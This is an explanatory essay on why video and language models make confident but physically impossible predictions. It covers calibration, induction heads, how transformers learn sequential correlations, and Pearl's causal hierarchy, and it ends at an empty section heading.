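# Why deep networks make confident but physically impossible predictions, and how learned sequences can pass for causal knowledge

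## What has to be explained, and the ideas needed

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Such networks now write text, draw pictures and generate video. Many of them learn by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Their predictions are often right, even where a person would need to know what causes what. But sometimes they include something physically impossible, and nothing in the output distinguishes that part from the rest.

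In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a video model on simulated balls moving at constant speed, then gave it three frames of a ball moving slowly from left to right. In some of the generated videos, the ball suddenly turned round and went left, although nothing had hit it. The ball kept its shape, and no blur or label marked the reversal as doubtful.

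We need to explain why a network that handles ordinary moving balls very well got an easy case wrong, and why the wrong video looked as finished as a correct one.

### How a network turns data into predictions

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on to the output. A "deep" network has many layers. The video models in the ball experiments had 12 to 28 layers and 22 million to 456 million adjustable numbers.

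Nobody sets those numbers by hand. Training begins with random weights and a prediction loss, which is a measure of how badly the network's prediction fits what really came next. For video, Kang and colleagues write it as

$$-\log p(I_{c+1}, \dots, I_L \mid I_1, \dots, I_c)$$

where the $I$s are frames, $c$ is the number of frames that the model receives and $L$ is the length of the whole video. If the model gives the true continuation a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. An automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over a very large number of examples. The formula has no term for inertia, gravity or cause. Any rule that predicts the training videos well will lower it.

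In a language model the last layer produces one score for each possible next word (strictly, for each word or piece of a word). Scores can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a text so far reads "The ball rolled towards the", and only three continuations are possible: "wall" with a score of 2, "door" with 1 and "moon" with 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It always gives the listed words probabilities that add up to 1, even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating these steps feeds the model's own outputs back to it as inputs, and researchers call a long prediction made this way a rollout.

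### Where the ball will be next

A camera takes one picture per second of a ball on a smooth floor. In the first picture, the ball is 3 m from a wall. It may be at rest, or rolling toward the wall or away from it, and one picture is not enough to tell which.

A network could still learn a lot from single pictures. If most of the red objects in its data are round, redness predicts roundness. This is a static correlation, a regularity among things present together. Text also contains them, and *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces one class of false answers from language models to correlations such as the one between surnames and nationalities. But static correlations of this kind can't show which way the ball is rolling.

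The ball moves from 3 m in the first picture to 5 m in the second, one second later. At a steady speed, it will be at 5 + (5 − 3) = 7 m in the third. The regularity is now a sequential correlation, between earlier and later positions. A network can learn this arithmetic from examples alone, because predicting "twice the latest position minus the one before" lowers its loss. For balls that roll freely, the arithmetic gives the same answers as the law of inertia, and agreements like this let learned sequences pass for causal knowledge.

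Two pictures are enough because together they determine the ball's state. A system's state is the set of present facts that determine its future, which for the ball are its position and velocity. Kang and colleagues write the general case as $z_{t+1} \approx z_t + \delta F(z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the state at frame $t$, $F$ is the rule by which it changes, and $\delta$ is the time between frames. Each frame is a picture of the state at that moment, and the video model receives only these pictures. If it recovered the state from them and applied something equivalent to $F$, it would have what researchers call a world model, an internal representation of a system's state and of the rules by which it changes. The number of pictures needed depends on the scene. Kang and colleagues supplied three frames for balls already in motion, but only one in other tests where every object started at rest,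 since there was no velocity to work out.

Good predictions at familiar speeds do not show which rule a network has learned. Suppose every ball in the training videos moves at between 2.5 and 4 units per second. Predicting the motion of a ball at 3.1 is interpolation, a prediction between known cases, even if that exact speed never occurred in training. Predicting it at 1 is extrapolation, a prediction outside the range that the data cover. The ball that reversed required extrapolation, because it was slower than any in its model's training data. Such inputs are also called out of distribution, a wider term for any input unlike the training data. Two rules could fit every training video perfectly: one moves the ball at its true speed, and the other moves it at its true speed or 2.5, whichever is larger. They give different predictions for any ball slower than 2.5. Which one a network learns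 depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data equally well.

### When order misleads about cause

In the earlier example with the floor and the camera, suppose that between the two pictures someone picks up the ball at 3 m and sets it down at rest at 5 m. The arithmetic still gives 7 m, but the ball stays at 5 m.

Picking up the ball is an intervention, which means that someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. Interventions are usually written do(x). The arithmetic uses a change in position as evidence of velocity, which works as long as nobody moves the ball. A rule can therefore predict very well from observation and still fail once somebody intervenes.

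Hidden common causes produce the same trouble on a larger scale. A hidden common cause is an unobserved factor that produces two events and so makes one predict the other. A speaker on Big Think gives the example that people with bigger hands tend to have bigger vocabularies, because adults have both and small children have neither. Putting the measurements in time order does not help. A child's hand size in January would predict how many words the child knows in June, but surgically enlarging the hand would not teach the child any more words. In symbols, P(vocabulary | hand size) differs from P(vocabulary | do(hand size)), and purely observational data give the first.

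The order of events is a much safer guide to causation when the earlier observation captures the whole state. A ball that someone sets rolling at 2 m per second from the 5 m mark will behave just like a ball that a camera happens to record there at that speed. So whether a learned sequence can substitute for causal knowledge depends partly on what the network's input includes.

### Three things called confidence

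"Confident" can refer to a high stated probability, agreement between repeated samples, or the sure tone or sharp image of a single output. A prediction can be confident in one of these senses but not in another.

When a model states a probability for an answer, that probability can be checked against results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If only 60% of them are right, the model is overconfident. Language models compute a probability for every word they produce, though chatbot users seldom see it. The probability of a word differs from the probability that the sentence is true. For example, a model might give "Oslo" a probability of only 0.5 as the next word after "The capital of Norway is" because "the city of Oslo" is also a natural continuation.

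When a model gives no number for its confidence, a tester can run it repeatedly on the same input and see whether the results agree. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) applies this idea to video. A language model first rewrites a request into ten versions that are more specific, and the video model then makes ten videos from each. Wide differences among the rewritten requests mean that the original was vague, as "a cat doing something" is vaguer than "a cat napping". Wide differences among videos made from the same specific request suggest that the video model lacks knowledge. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model trained only on cats and dogs is asked to show a roaring lion. One run might produce a large cat meowing in a park, and another a cat in a forest making a sound like a bark.

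They also had to change how they measured calibration, because the standard scores need answers that are either right or wrong, and videos can be more or less accurate. They ranked the requests by uncertainty and by accuracy, and found that the more uncertain ones generally had less accurate videos. Measuring confidence by agreement has a weakness, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. When the researchers asked for a video of "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach, the model produced Albert Einstein. A model that did so on every run would count as highly confident.

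A sure tone or sharp image is a property of the output alone, but it influences the person who sees it. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) described this effect for a program that turned tiny pictures of faces into detailed ones. Baker and Kanade wrote that the program added no new information about the person in the picture, yet they expected that people asked whether they had seen that person before "would be much more confident in their response" with the detailed version.

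A video model can look certain in this way without reporting any probability because of how it generates video. Most current video models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until one clear video remains. Each training video shows one definite outcome, and so does each generated video. Suppose a model in effect gives a ball a 90% chance of rolling on and a 10% chance of reversing. About one run in ten will then show a crisp reversal, and nothing in that video will indicate that the chance was only 10%. The uncertainty appears only as differences between runs, so someone who watches a single video cannot see it.

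Existing video models cannot express their confidence, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). To add a measure of confidence, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a second, smaller network on a video model's internal signals. For each small patch of the video, this network estimates the probability that the patch is within a chosen distance of the true one, and the estimates appear as a coloured map over the picture. They were well calibrated on footage of robot arms. An ordinary generated video doesn't include these estimates, because they come from the added network.

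The reversing ball therefore looked certain, but its appearance doesn't show how likely the model was to generate a reversal. Kang and colleagues describe the reversals as occasional. Measuring their probability would require running the model many times on the same three frames and counting how often the ball reversed.

### The word "hallucination"

The usual name for such errors, "hallucination", was first used for something useful. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, wanted a network that could clean up fingerprint images, in which sweat pores leave holes in the ridges. As a first step, he looked for a network that would produce clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, and he called this step "hallucination". Baker and Kanade used the word similarly for the pixels their program added when enlarging small images of faces.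 For each spot in the input, the program found the best match in a collection of sharp face images and used its fine detail. This worked far better than standard enlargement on faces, but it did worse on a set of other photographs, mostly outdoor scenes.

In work on language, "hallucination" came to mean a fault. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) recounts that early comparisons of neural translation systems with older ones had already found that the neural systems tended to "sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. Many of the definitions from 2019 and 2020 collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) describe text that is fluent but unfaithful to its source. Under some of them, even a true sentence in a summary was a hallucination if the original document did not support it. Later writers widened the term to cover any fluent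 statement that is factually wrong.

The term "hallucination" can also cover impossible scenes, because all these uses compare an output with some standard of what is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, call that standard a reference world. It may be a document, a database or a simulator, and an output is a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false there. Their example is the sentence "Sherlock Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address". This is a true answer about the real world, but it contradicts the source if the question is about a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street. If the laws of motion are the reference world, pictures that show a ball reversing for no reason also contain a false claim.

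Liu and colleagues would also reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, and exclude those of a model that was rewarded in training for sounding sure. That definition assumes a cause that is still disputed. It is safer here to use the word more loosely, for fluent or detailed output that is false, or impossible in the world it depicts. Some people reject the word altogether. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, objects that it implies faulty perception in a system that perceives nothing, and would rather call the model wrong.

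### Four explanations

Researchers explain these errors in four main ways, and more than one of the explanations may be true at once.

- Networks learn which things tend to follow or accompany which, and they err when a frequent but false association outweighs the correct one, as *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* argues for text.
- Predicting well enough does lead a network to the mechanism behind the data, and impossible output appears when the input leaves out part of the state or the network's design does not suit the problem.
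- Training data fix the learned function only where there are examples, and beyond them the network's inductive bias decides what comes out.
- Training and testing give more credit for a lucky guess than for an admission of doubt, so models produce definite answers where their information runs out.

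## How layered networks learn what follows what

All four explanations hold only if a network can learn from examples alone how later events depend on earlier ones. This learning is easiest to follow in language models, because researchers can train small ones on sequences whose rules they have set and inspect the weights. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the network design behind most current language models and many video models.

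### How attention brings in earlier words

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. At first, the list records only the token and its position. Each layer then adds to these numbers. Within a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, and attention carries information between positions. Without attention, a model would have to predict the word after "the" from "the" alone.

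Each layer has one or more attention heads. From the numbers at every position, a head computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a close match gives a high score. Softmax turns the scores into shares. The head then averages the values according to these shares, and the result becomes part of the current position's list. In symbols, for current position $i$,

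$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that position $j$ receives. Scores of 4, 0 and 0 give shares of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so nearly everything the head passes on comes from one place. Researchers say that the head "attends" to that place. Training determines how a head computes its queries, keys and values, and therefore what counts as a match.

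An attention head can match on a picture's place in the sequence as well as on its content. In the rolling ball example, a head that always attended to the previous picture would bring the ball's earlier position, 3, together with its latest one, 5. The network needs both to compute the next position as 5 + (5 − 3).

The sums in the formula stop at the current position, so no head can copy from a later token. This restriction lets a model train on a whole text at once, since no position can access the token it must predict. A text of 1,000 tokens supplies 999 predictions to score.

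### An induction head, step by step

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model's next word is "Sally". It can't have learned this particular aunt's name in training, so the name has to come from the text itself. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to fetch it:

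1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before and copies it. The list at "Sally" now holds two facts, that the token is "Sally" and that its predecessor was "Aunt".
2. In a later layer, a head at the final "Aunt" compares its own token with the predecessors that the earlier layer recorded. The best match is at "Sally".
3. The later head copies "Sally" to the final position, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

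The later head is called an induction head. It can't find "Sally" by searching for the earlier "Aunt", because attention never carries information from later tokens back to earlier ones, so the list at that "Aunt" contains nothing about "Sally". Marking each token with its predecessor lets the head search instead for the token that came after "Aunt".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and must make that token more likely to be predicted. Because the tokens are random, a memorised table of common phrases would not help. The head applies a general rule, "what followed this before will follow it again", to whatever tokens the text contains.

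If a token has occurred several times, the head can average over what followed it. Suppose "Sally" has followed "Aunt" twice and "Mary" has followed it once. Counting each occurrence equally gives "Sally" two thirds and "Mary" one third, which estimates the probability of each name after "Aunt" in this text. The model has then learned a sequential correlation from its input without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

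### Why one layer is not enough

A single layer cannot take these steps in order, but it might have some other way to get the same answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that any such way needs a very large network. In their version of the task, the network must give, for every token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. They measure size as the number of heads $h$, times the length $m$ of the list at each position, times the number of bits $p$ that store each number. For a text of $n$ tokens, a one-layer transformer needs

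$$h \cdot m \cdot p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that its size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed while $p$ grows only like the logarithm of $n$. If the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the minimum for one layer becomes a thousand times larger, while the logarithm only doubles.

The proof uses the network to send messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has the position of one bit in it. Alice may send Bob only one message, and Bob must use it to name the bit at his position. Alice doesn't know that position, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits.

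Alice and Bob can use the induction task to play this game. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and a final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice's string is 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The token after the first question mark is 0, which is the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer transformer, each token's contribution to the average at the final question mark doesn't depend on the token's neighbours. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without knowing where Bob's question mark is. She sends the totals to Bob, who adds his own and reads off the answer. Her message has roughly $h \cdot m \cdot p$ bits. If the network were small and always right, Bob could recover any one of Alice's $k$ bits from a message shorter than $k$ bits, which is impossible. This method fails when there is a second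 layer, because the first layer has already marked each of Alice's bits with the symbol that Bob put before it, and she can't work out those contributions alone.

According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough when the next token depends on several preceding ones, however many. These results concern what a network of a given size could compute, but training may not produce a network that does so. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed the training of a simplified transformer. The time until an induction head appeared grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the time.

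### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed during a short period early on. During the same period, the models became much better at using their context, as measured by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. A change to the network's design that shifted when the heads formed also shifted the improvement. The researchers proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Switching the heads off in small models without MLPs reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

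Later experiments found a smaller role for induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on few-shot prompts, each with ten worked examples of a task followed by a new case. Success depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task, and this dependence was stronger in larger models. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.

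Yin and Steinhardt also explain why Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Few-shot accuracy is a different ability from improving between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and induction heads matter more for the second. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three other models, where removing induction heads had a larger effect later in the text. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction.

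Models of moderate size still need induction heads for plain repetition of patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion did much worse, but still better than chance. Copying also depends on other components. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models tested, but switching off the MLP in the same layer harmed copying at least as much as switching off the head.

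Commercial models have a looser version of the same mechanism. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads throughout the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers respond to approximate matches, such as a word and its translation, or "aunt" and "uncle". In one poem, a head at the word "gleam" matched its sound to "dream", attended to the line break after "dream", and copied that line break as a literal induction head would.

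Kamath and colleagues tested the Aunt Sally case by removing the signal that marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. They removed it in 3–10% of the heads, and only where the heads used it for matching. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. So the match causes the prediction, but it depends on more than the identity of the preceding word. Approximate matching lets a model reuse a sequence in a new case that resembles an old one, which helps when both cases work the same way but can mislead when the resemblance is superficial.

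### What a network learns first

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Their chains had two or three symbols. Each training sequence came from a new chain with its own random probabilities, so the network could not rely on memorising one chain and had to work out the probabilities from each sequence.

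Suppose the sequence so far is 1 2 1 2 1 2 1. A network that only counts symbols finds four 1s and three 2s, so it slightly favours 1 as the next symbol. A network that counts pairs finds that 2 has followed 1 all three times. The best estimate of the probability that symbol $j$ comes after symbol $i$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of possible symbols. Here this gives 2 a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. The 1 in the numerator keeps the estimate from reaching certainty after only a few observations.

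The networks learned this solution in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Their loss dropped quickly as they learned to predict from the frequencies of single symbols, then stayed almost level for a long time. A second sharp drop brought them close to the best possible predictions, which use the preceding symbol. By then their attention patterns matched those of an induction head, with one layer attending one step back and the next attending to the symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one. The loss of a one-layer network never made the second drop.

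The long pause has to do with how the two layers depend on each other. In a simplified model that Edelman and colleagues could analyse exactly, the part that matches symbols receives a useful training signal from the start. Training at first pushes the other part, which should look one step back, to look at the current symbol, and this favours simple counting. That part receives a clear signal to look back only once the matching part is roughly right.

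Counting symbols may even slow the network's learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains where symbol frequencies gave no useful information, the networks learned the dependence on the preceding symbol much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A transformer with three heads per layer, trained on sequences in which each symbol depended on the two before it, went through the same stages in the same order, followed by another stage for the longer dependence.

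*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found a similar order in models trained on ordinary text. The study compared 1,418 snapshots of models, with up to 12 billion parameters, against simple statistics of the training text. The models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer runs of up to five words. Small models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, went through the same phases, so the order does not depend on the transformer's form of attention.

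Later in training, models still partly follow the simple patterns they learned early. When the influence of word frequency peaked, three measures together explained 86–98% of the variation in the log-probabilities that the models gave to words: the word's frequency, how often it followed the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Later, these measures still explained at least half of the variation, even in the largest models. The models also continued to give common words a higher probability than the preceding words justified.

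A mathematical account of the earliest stage comes from Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. They calculated how the first training steps change the weights of a transformer without MLPs, and found that three statistics of the text determine the result:

- how often one token directly follows another, as "ball" follows "red";
- how similar the tokens are that come before two given words, which makes "happy" and "sad" partly interchangeable;
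- how often one word appears anywhere earlier in the text when another occurs, as "pond" does with "fish".

After $s$ training steps of size $\eta$, the weights that turn a position's numbers into predictions have grown roughly in proportion to $s\eta$, and they hold the statistic for directly neighbouring tokens. The weights that control attention grow only like $(s\eta)^4$, which is far smaller while $s\eta$ is small, so the model predicts from neighbouring tokens well before it attends selectively. In a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories, the calculated weights were still close to the real ones after 100 passes through the data. In Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs and was trained on ordinary text, the match was strong early in training but weakened as the model learned more than these associations.

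Deep networks therefore learn both sequential and static correlations. The link between "fish" and "pond" is close to a static correlation. Although a language model reads "pond" before it predicts "fish", the statistic ignores the distance between the words and mostly reflects that they belong to the same scenes. The similarity in meaning that Michaelov and colleagues measured also ignores word order, yet it helped to explain the models' predictions even after the researchers had accounted for frequencies and five-word runs. A model's answer can therefore draw on which words followed which, which words tend to appear together, and which words are common.

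### How training finds the token that matters

In a chain, the useful token is always one step back, but in other sequences it may be anywhere earlier. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) show in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* how a network can learn to find it through training. They generate each sequence from a hidden diagram, in which an arrow runs from one position to a later one if the token at the first position, called the parent, sets the probabilities for the token at the second. For example, position 5 might depend on position 3, and position 4 on position 2. The arrows are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities change between sequences, and the network is not told where the arrows are.

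Their explanation rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Take a chain of 0s and 1s in which each token copies its parent with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. Both values are equally common, so without other information a token is worth one bit of uncertainty. Once the parent is known, the remaining uncertainty is

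$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The parent therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the token.

The grandparent, two steps back, agrees with the token if both copies succeed or both fail, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By the same calculation, knowing the grandparent leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.32 bits of information about the token. The token three steps back carries about 0.20 bits.

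Mutual information has to fall in this way because any information the grandparent carries about the token comes through the parent, and each step can lose information but not add it. This rule is called the data processing inequality. An observer who could calculate the mutual information between every pair of positions could find each token's parent by choosing the earlier position with the highest value.

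Nichani and colleagues proved that training does nearly the same thing without calculating the figures separately. The gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, pushes the first layer's attention toward a token's parent with a strength equal to the $\chi^2$-mutual information between the two. This variant of mutual information is 0.64 for the parent and 0.41 for the grandparent in the example. The push toward any other position is at most the average of that position's figure and the parent's, so the limit for the grandparent is about 0.52, still below 0.64.

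Attention to the parent therefore grows fastest, and softmax reduces attention to the other positions by the same amount. By the end, almost all the attention goes to the parent, and the first layer contains a copy of the hidden diagram. If a token has no parent, training doesn't favor any position, so its attention stays evenly spread. The second layer then learns to find earlier tokens whose parents match the current token, and to average them. If every token's parent is the token just before it, the result is an induction head.

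While learning, a network can pick up correlations it doesn't need. Edelman and colleagues noticed that shortly before the induction head formed, the first layer paid extra attention to tokens an odd number of steps back, although only the token one step back was useful. This pattern can arise in two-symbol chains because some mostly repeat the same symbol and others mostly alternate. In both kinds, the symbol three steps back is usually the same as the symbol one step back, so the network can use it as a substitute. The symbol two steps back usually matches the symbol one step back in repeating chains and differs from it in alternating ones, so its usefulness cancels out over many chains.

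Mutual information has no direction. In the example, a token's child carries 0.53 bits about it, exactly as much as its parent does. The network attends to the parent because it can't attend to later positions, so the arrow's direction comes entirely from the order of the sequence.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem applies to a simplified setting in which each token has at most one parent and the diagram never changes. Every symbol must have some minimum chance of following every other, knowing the parent must help predict the child, and no symbol may be favored on average across all the chains. The transformer has only two layers of attention, with most of its weights held at zero. Training adjusts the first layer alone and then the second, using the exact average loss over all possible sequences. Nichani and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers without fixing those weights,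 and the same copy of the diagram appeared in the first layer.

Within these limits, the network makes accurate predictions even for probabilities quite unlike those in training, as long as the arrows are the same as in training, no transition is too rare, and the sequence is long enough.

Tokens with several parents are harder. Nichani and colleagues designed a transformer that gives each parent its own attention head. In their experiments with two and three parents, training arrived at this design, but they did not prove that it always would. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) explains one obstacle: if every head follows plain mutual information, several may settle on the same parent and miss the others. Its proof uses a modified measure so that different heads learn different parents.

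A fixed diagram also describes language poorly, because a verb may depend on the word just before it in one sentence and on a subject ten words back in another. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studied sequences whose pattern of dependence varies, and showed how a three-layer transformer can infer from the sequence which pattern applies and use it to select what to copy.

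The theorem's most important assumption for understanding confident errors is that each token's cause, its parent, is another token in the same sequence. The most informative earlier token is then the cause itself. Text and video may omit the cause, in which case the best available predictor may be another effect of that cause, unless the network can infer the cause from the rest of the input.

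## The view that networks learn succession and not cause

Low air pressure causes a barometer's needle to fall and, a few hours later, a storm to arrive. If a network's training data record the needle and the weather but not the pressure, the needle is the best predictor available, and the network will learn to rely on it. On the view that networks learn succession, all predictors are in this position to some degree. They learn what tends to follow what, and they are right as long as those patterns hold.

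### The barometer in numbers

Suppose that low pressure occurs on 30% of days. The needle falls on 90% of those days and on 10% of other days. A storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of others, whatever the needle does. On average, 1,000 days would look like this:

| Needle | Pressure | Days | Storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Low | 270 | 216 |
| Falls | Normal | 70 | 7 |
| Stays up | Low | 30 | 24 |
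| Stays up | Normal | 630 | 63 |

The needle falls on 340 days, and storms follow on 223 of them, or 66%. It stays up on 660 days, and storms follow on 87 of them, or 13%. A perfect predictor that receives only the needle's position therefore predicts a storm with 66% probability after a fall and 13% otherwise.

Now someone forces the needle down every morning. The pressure is still low on 30% of days, so the chance of a storm is

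$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{fall})) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

The predictor still gives 66%, which was perfectly calibrated on ordinary days but is more than twice the true rate on these days. Nothing in the input distinguishes the two kinds of day.

Training even moves the weights away from the answer that is correct whenever someone sets the needle by hand. A network that always gives that answer, 31%, has an average prediction loss of 0.62 on the original records, while a network that gives 66% and 13% has a loss of about 0.48.

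More records of the same kind would not help. In an imaginary world where the needle controls the weather, it could fall at random on 34% of days and raise the chance of a storm from 13% to 66%. Records of needles and storms from that world would have the same statistics as records from ours, but forcing the needle down would give storms on 66% of days there and 31% here. A million extra days would make the figures of 66% and 13% more precise without showing which world the records came from. A different kind of record, such as one that includes the pressure, would help. When the pressure is low, storms follow on 80% of days whether or not the needle fell, so the needle doesn't improve the predictions of a network that also receives the pressure.

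### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match with seeing, doing and imagining:

- **Association**, written P(y | x): how likely is a storm, given that the needle fell?
- **Intervention**, written P(y | do(x)): how likely is a storm if someone forces the needle down?
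- **Counterfactual**, written P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′): the needle stayed up and no storm came, but would one have come if the needle had fallen?

All three have exact answers once someone specifies a structural causal model. The model has background variables with given probabilities and a rule that computes each observed variable from the others and the background variables. An intervention replaces one rule with a constant and leaves the rest alone. In the barometer example, forcing the needle down replaces "the needle usually falls when pressure is low" with "the needle falls" and leaves the rules for pressure and storms unchanged.

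Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which observed survival rates are a poor guide to what would happen if everyone received a treatment. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of these patients, and nobody else, have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe a certain drug for it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. The drug appears to help in the records because doctors mostly gave it to people who were likely to survive anyway.

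A counterfactual question is about patients whose outcome is already settled. Among those who went without the drug and survived, about 89% would have died if they had taken it. No experiment can measure this figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patients differently. *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains that randomized trials can answer questions about interventions, but answering counterfactual questions requires knowing the rules themselves, or at least some of their properties.

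### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two barometer worlds are an instance of a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that knowledge at one of Pearl's levels is almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. If someone drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because for every model, another one produces the same observations but different effects of intervention.

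The proof shows how to build the rival model. If the observed variables depend on each other, a single hidden common cause can produce the whole pattern in the rival model, with no observed variable affecting any other. If they are independent, the rival model can contain an effect that never appears in the observations. Suppose that half of all patients receive a treatment, and that half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. The treatment may do nothing, but the records would look the same if the untreated patients who did not recover, a quarter of the total, would have recovered with it. Giving it to everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

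The theorem applies however large the network is. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied models in which a neural network computes each causal rule. They proved that for any true set of mechanisms, some model of this kind gives the right answers at all three levels. But other models of the same kind fit the observations equally well and disagree about interventions, so training on observations alone may produce any of them, even though the network can represent the true mechanisms. Xia and colleagues also quote Pearl, who wrote that as long as deep-learning systems have only observational data and no causal model, they "will never be able to answer questions about interventions".

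The theorem from Bareinboim and colleagues applies to a learner that makes no further assumptions. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a related theorem, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligibly small in a mathematical sense. Much more is possible with assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. A statistician who has the pressure readings, and who assumes that pressure is the only common cause of needle and storm, can calculate the 31% without touching a barometer. *Causal Inference* (2025) treats this need for extra assumptions as part of what defines the field.

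A network's inductive bias also amounts to assumptions of a sort, which may happen to suit the problem. But if the training data contain only observations, prediction errors will never show that the network is wrong about the effects of interventions.

### When the past is a good guide to cause

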